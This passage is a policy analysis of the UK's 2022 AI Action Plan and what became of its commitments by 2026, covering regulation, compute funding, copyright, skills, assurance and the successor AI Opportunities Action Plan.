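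The government answered in the white paper that legislating too early would burden businesses, especially small ones, and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. Ministers said the central functions would support regulators without undermining their independence. The argument for waiting is reasonable, but it does not address another of the Bristol group's objections, that nobody had mapped the regulators' existing powers. Without that mapping, it is very hard to tell whether the regulators can cover AI between them. DSIT had studied only a small number of regulators and found that some were much better prepared than others. More research on their ability to apply the framework was to follow in the six months after publication.

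Roberts and colleagues were more sympathetic to the basic design. They thought existing regulators could respond flexibly to different uses of AI, but doubted that ministers would give them enough money or power. They pointed to the data protection bill that the government had introduced on the day it published the Action Plan. The bill would give the Information Commissioner a duty to consider growth and innovation, and require government approval for some of the regulator's guidance. They also thought the white paper neglected devolution. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are largely responsible for health, for instance, and might not want to follow the UK government's approach to AI.

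The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023) wanted legislation to make the principles clear and mandatory. But the law lecturer Asress Gikay (2023) supported the government's approach in *The UK's pro-innovation AI regulatory framework is a step in the right direction*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also saw "real promise" in the white paper, and was especially pleased that the government recognised that foundation models might need different regulation.

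### A year late

The Strategy had promised the white paper for early 2022, with a deadline of late March in its table of key actions. In the Action Plan, the UK Government moved the date to "towards the end of the year" without mentioning the earlier deadline. A ministerial statement to Parliament on the day the Action Plan was published, in Hansard's *AI* (2022), promised the white paper "later in the year". It appeared on 29 March 2023, a year and a week after the original deadline.

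DSIT wrote that there was "no time to waste" but did not explain why the white paper was delayed. Political changes probably contributed, as Britain had changed prime minister twice since the Plan came out and responsibility for AI had moved to a new department. The call for views also took time, but it led to the central functions and the proposed legal duty, so some of the delay was useful.

The white paper took its description of AI, most of its principles and its reliance on existing regulators from the 2022 policy paper. The Action Plan had little apparent influence on it. The white paper and the Plan both mention the assurance roadmap, the Standards Hub and the defence policy, but the Plan only reported that other bodies had produced them. The main text of the white paper refers to the Strategy and repeatedly to the policy paper, but never to the Plan.

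## What became of the Action Plan's commitments, 2023 to 2026

Ministers promised in the Action Plan to update it every year and to develop metrics and baseline data. No yearly update seems to have been published. The UK Government web page for the Plan lists no change since 18 July 2022, and when public auditors reviewed the government's record in March 2024, they discussed only the original edition. A second edition was due around July 2023. By then both ministers who signed the first had left the cabinet and DSIT had taken over AI policy, so it is quite possible that nobody decided to drop the updates and the new department never took them on.

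### The baseline data

The government did better on measurement. In March 2023 it published a study of the British AI industry, which the UK government described as a baseline for future policy. It has repeated the exercise since, and the law firm Burges Salmon set the results for three years side by side:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| Revenue from AI | £10.6 billion | £14.2 billion | £23.9 billion |
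| Jobs in AI roles | 50,040 | 64,539 | 86,139 |
| Gross value added | £3.7 billion | £5.8 billion | £11.8 billion |

The last column comes from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, published in September 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, the landing page for the series, describes the series as annual and covering 2022 to 2025.

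The growth is impressive, but the bottom row needs careful interpretation. Gross value added, which is roughly what companies produce minus what they buy from others, more than tripled in two years, while employment rose by 72%. In the first study, the UK government estimated that large AI companies turned 60p of every £1 of revenue into value added, and smaller ones much less. If large companies earned a bigger share of the revenue in 2024, total value added would rise even if no company had become more productive.

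The figures also don't show whether the Strategy helped, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and demand for AI would have grown under almost any policy. The studies cover companies that develop AI, whereas the Strategy's second pillar was about everyone else using it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) now covers how businesses use AI and what stops them. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out how statisticians plan to measure AI's effect on the whole economy.

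The government eventually produced indicators, but it no longer uses them to judge the Strategy. In the foreword to the 2024 study, the AI minister called the study "critical to monitoring the implementation of the Action Plan", referring to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025.

### What the auditors found

The most authoritative assessment of the 2022 Plan is in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The office audits public spending for Parliament, and its report covers only the public sector's own use of AI, which the Strategy had wanted to make an example of safe and ethical practice. The auditors concluded that the government had lacked a coherent plan for achieving this. Many bodies were responsible for parts of the work, without clear accountability or any measure of progress. The Action Plan summarised activity but had no outcome measures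 or detailed implementation plans for the public sector.

They also found that the Office for AI had set up a cross-government group to oversee delivery of the Strategy, and that this group disbanded in March 2022, the month of the Strategy's six-month deadline and four months before ministers published the Plan. DSIT created a replacement, a board of directors from across government, in October 2023. Officials may well have coordinated informally in the 19 months between, but the lack of a formal group helps to explain why the Plan reads like a collection of separate returns from departments.

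Government adoption of AI was still limited. Of the 87 government bodies that answered the National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 21% had an AI strategy. Few used the transparency standard for algorithms that the Plan had reported as piloted. In February 2024 DSIT announced that it would make the standard compulsory for government departments, which the Plan had left undecided.

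The auditors recommended an implementation plan with published performance metrics, which is almost exactly what the Strategy had promised in 2021. They also worried that neither DSIT nor the Cabinet Office was clearly responsible for policy on public sector AI. The government has since settled that point, though not necessarily in response to the auditors. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and public sector adoption under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced on 22 July that year, and other departments absorbed the rest of DSIT.

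### Compute: promised, cancelled and promised again

In March 2023, Zoubin Ghahramani's compute review recommended an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and a separate facility for AI researchers. The government promised about £900 million for the two in that month's Budget. This quick and generous response supports the case for having replaced the Strategy's smaller review with one that reported to the Chancellor.

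In August 2024, a month after Labour won the general election, the new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects. About £800 million of this was for the exascale supercomputer planned for the University of Edinburgh, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a computing facility for researchers. Ministers said the previous government had announced the spending without setting aside the money. In June 2025 the government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with £750 million.

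Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the previous government had already funded, survived the cuts and opened in July 2025. According to the UK Government progress report of January 2026, ministers have also earmarked up to £250 million for renting cloud computing for researchers and plan to expand the supercomputer capacity at Cambridge sixfold. The UK Government puts national AI compute at 21 exaFLOPs in 2025, up from 2 the year before, with a target of 420 by 2030. (An exascale machine manages one exaFLOP, but AI calculations can use less precise numbers and so run faster, which is why Britain can have 21 exaFLOPs of AI compute and still be waiting for its exascale machine.)

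The commitment on compute has progressed further than the others covered here. But a research group that planned its work around the 2023 Budget would have lost its machine in 2024 and been promised it again in 2025. That sort of uncertainty makes it hard to hire staff and apply for grants, which research groups have to do years ahead.

### Copyright: back to the law of 2014

To train a language model, a developer copies huge numbers of texts, many of them under copyright. British law has an exception for this kind of copying, known as text and data mining, but it applies only to non-commercial research, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains. The Plan's entry on intellectual property was based on a government proposal of June 2022 to extend the exception to any purpose, including commercial AI. Publishers and artists could still have charged for access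 to their work, but they could not have opted out of the mining or charged separately for it.

Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected strongly, and in February 2023 ministers told Parliament that they would not proceed. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the next government favoured a compromise that would let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out. Many in the creative industries thought this put the burden on the wrong people, because a photographer or novelist would have to find and use the opt-out for every work.

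The government also stopped treating an opt-out as its preferred option on 18 March, as the committee chair Caroline Dinenage noted in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October to the creative industries minister. The government had not said what it would do instead. Dinenage also asked when a consultation on digital replicas of real people, due in the summer, would begin, and which minister was now in charge of AI and copyright. The July reorganisation had apparently made clear who was responsible for AI strategy, but not who was responsible for copyright.

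Other attempts to change the position have had little success so far. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan with more than 10,000 signatures, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review. In November the picture agency Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal to find the AI company Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright, after losing on that point in the High Court in 2025. The case will not settle every UK question about AI and copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

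The Plan presented the 2022 consultation as complete. More than four years later, the copyright exception for text and data mining is no wider, and companies that train commercial models in Britain without a licence still risk being sued.

### Scholarships and skills

The conversion-course scholarships, due to start in 2023, are harder to trace than the supercomputers. The UK Government does not mention the scheme in the skills section of its January 2026 report, or say there how many students received the money or went on to work in AI. That is a pity, because the courses had an unusually clear test of success: whether graduates in history or biology ended up in AI jobs.

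The report covers newer schemes instead. The Spärck AI scholarship pays full tuition and living costs for "hundreds" of master's students at nine universities. TechGrad, for undergraduates, was to start with up to 350 students in 2026 and grow to as many as 900 a year. Both take a different approach from the conversion scholarships, which ministers meant to widen the range of people who worked in AI. The government describes the Spärck scholarship as a way to attract and retain "world-leading talent". There is a case for both aims, but attracting such talent is not a substitute for widening the range of people in the field.

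Ministers also want to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030, and report that companies have delivered more than a million free courses. That figure counts courses, so it doesn't show how many people took them or what they learned.

### Assurance and standards

The AI Standards Hub opened its online platform in October 2022, as planned. The National Physical Laboratory, one of the Hub's founding partners, now has a Centre for AI Measurement. The Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap has succeeded the CDEI's 2021 assurance roadmap. The UK Government has added an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026, though this is very small compared with spending on compute. The government still aims to create a market for trustworthy audits, which suggests that the market did not develop very far by itself.

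### Regulation without a bill

The government responded to the white paper consultation in February 2024. DSIT kept its five principles and still gave them no legal force. It asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and offered £10 million to help them build expertise. A year earlier it had expected to introduce a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, but it did not do so. It did accept that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules eventually.

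Labour took office in July 2024 and said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but no bill followed. In January 2026 the government was still consulting on the AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide sandbox, nearly three years after the white paper proposed a pilot sandbox with several regulators. Individual regulators moved faster. The medicines regulator, for example, had begun the second phase of a sandbox for medical AI, which would include assistants that suggest diagnoses.

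Pressure for a law grew in autumn 2026. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said a ban was not the right approach. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a more moderate request, for legislation with duties proportionate to the risk of each system. Ministers replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), much as DCMS had done in July 2022.

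Ten days later Burnham sounded far more worried. While giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, he read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In the transcript that Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute warns that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it says it is highly uncertain. The Action Plan did not cover this subject.

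Burnham's answer was international. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four proposed guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

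Britain hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for a bill.

This order makes some sense, because the leading AI companies work across borders and respondents to the 2022 policy paper had already worried about complying with several sets of rules. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, so a strong agreement will be hard to reach, and the target date is November 2027. Burnham admitted that governments might need to start on safeguards before then. Britain could pass its own law in the meantime, and the four guardrails would be a reasonable first draft.

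### The plan that took its place

Instead of updating the 2022 Plan, Labour commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a new one, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and published it in January 2025 with a response to each recommendation. The similar names hide quite different designs:

| | Action Plan, July 2022 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Government departments | An outside adviser, with a government response |
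| Contents | 46 entries, mostly on past activity | 50 numbered recommendations |
| Follow-up | Yearly updates promised | Progress report after a year, and a public dashboard |
| Compute | Launch of a review | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 |

Some of the work has continued. The Strategy had promised to "consider" which government datasets to open up, but the Plan left this out. The work resumed with the National Data Library, which has more than £100 million in funding and has published guidelines on preparing official data for AI. Innovate UK has expanded its programme to help businesses adopt AI. The government and the Wellcome research charity have committed up to £600 million to a single service for health data, three times the sum for secure health research in the 2022 Plan.

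In January 2026 the UK Government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that ministers had met only half of the commitments on regulation. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth* (Hersey, 2026) also found the least progress in that area.

The government still assesses its own progress, and it can meet a commitment long before anyone benefits. For example, it had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and power, but listed moving them "from designation to delivery" as a task for the coming year. But anyone can look up an individual action on the UK Government dashboard and dispute the government's assessment, which was much harder with the 2022 Plan.
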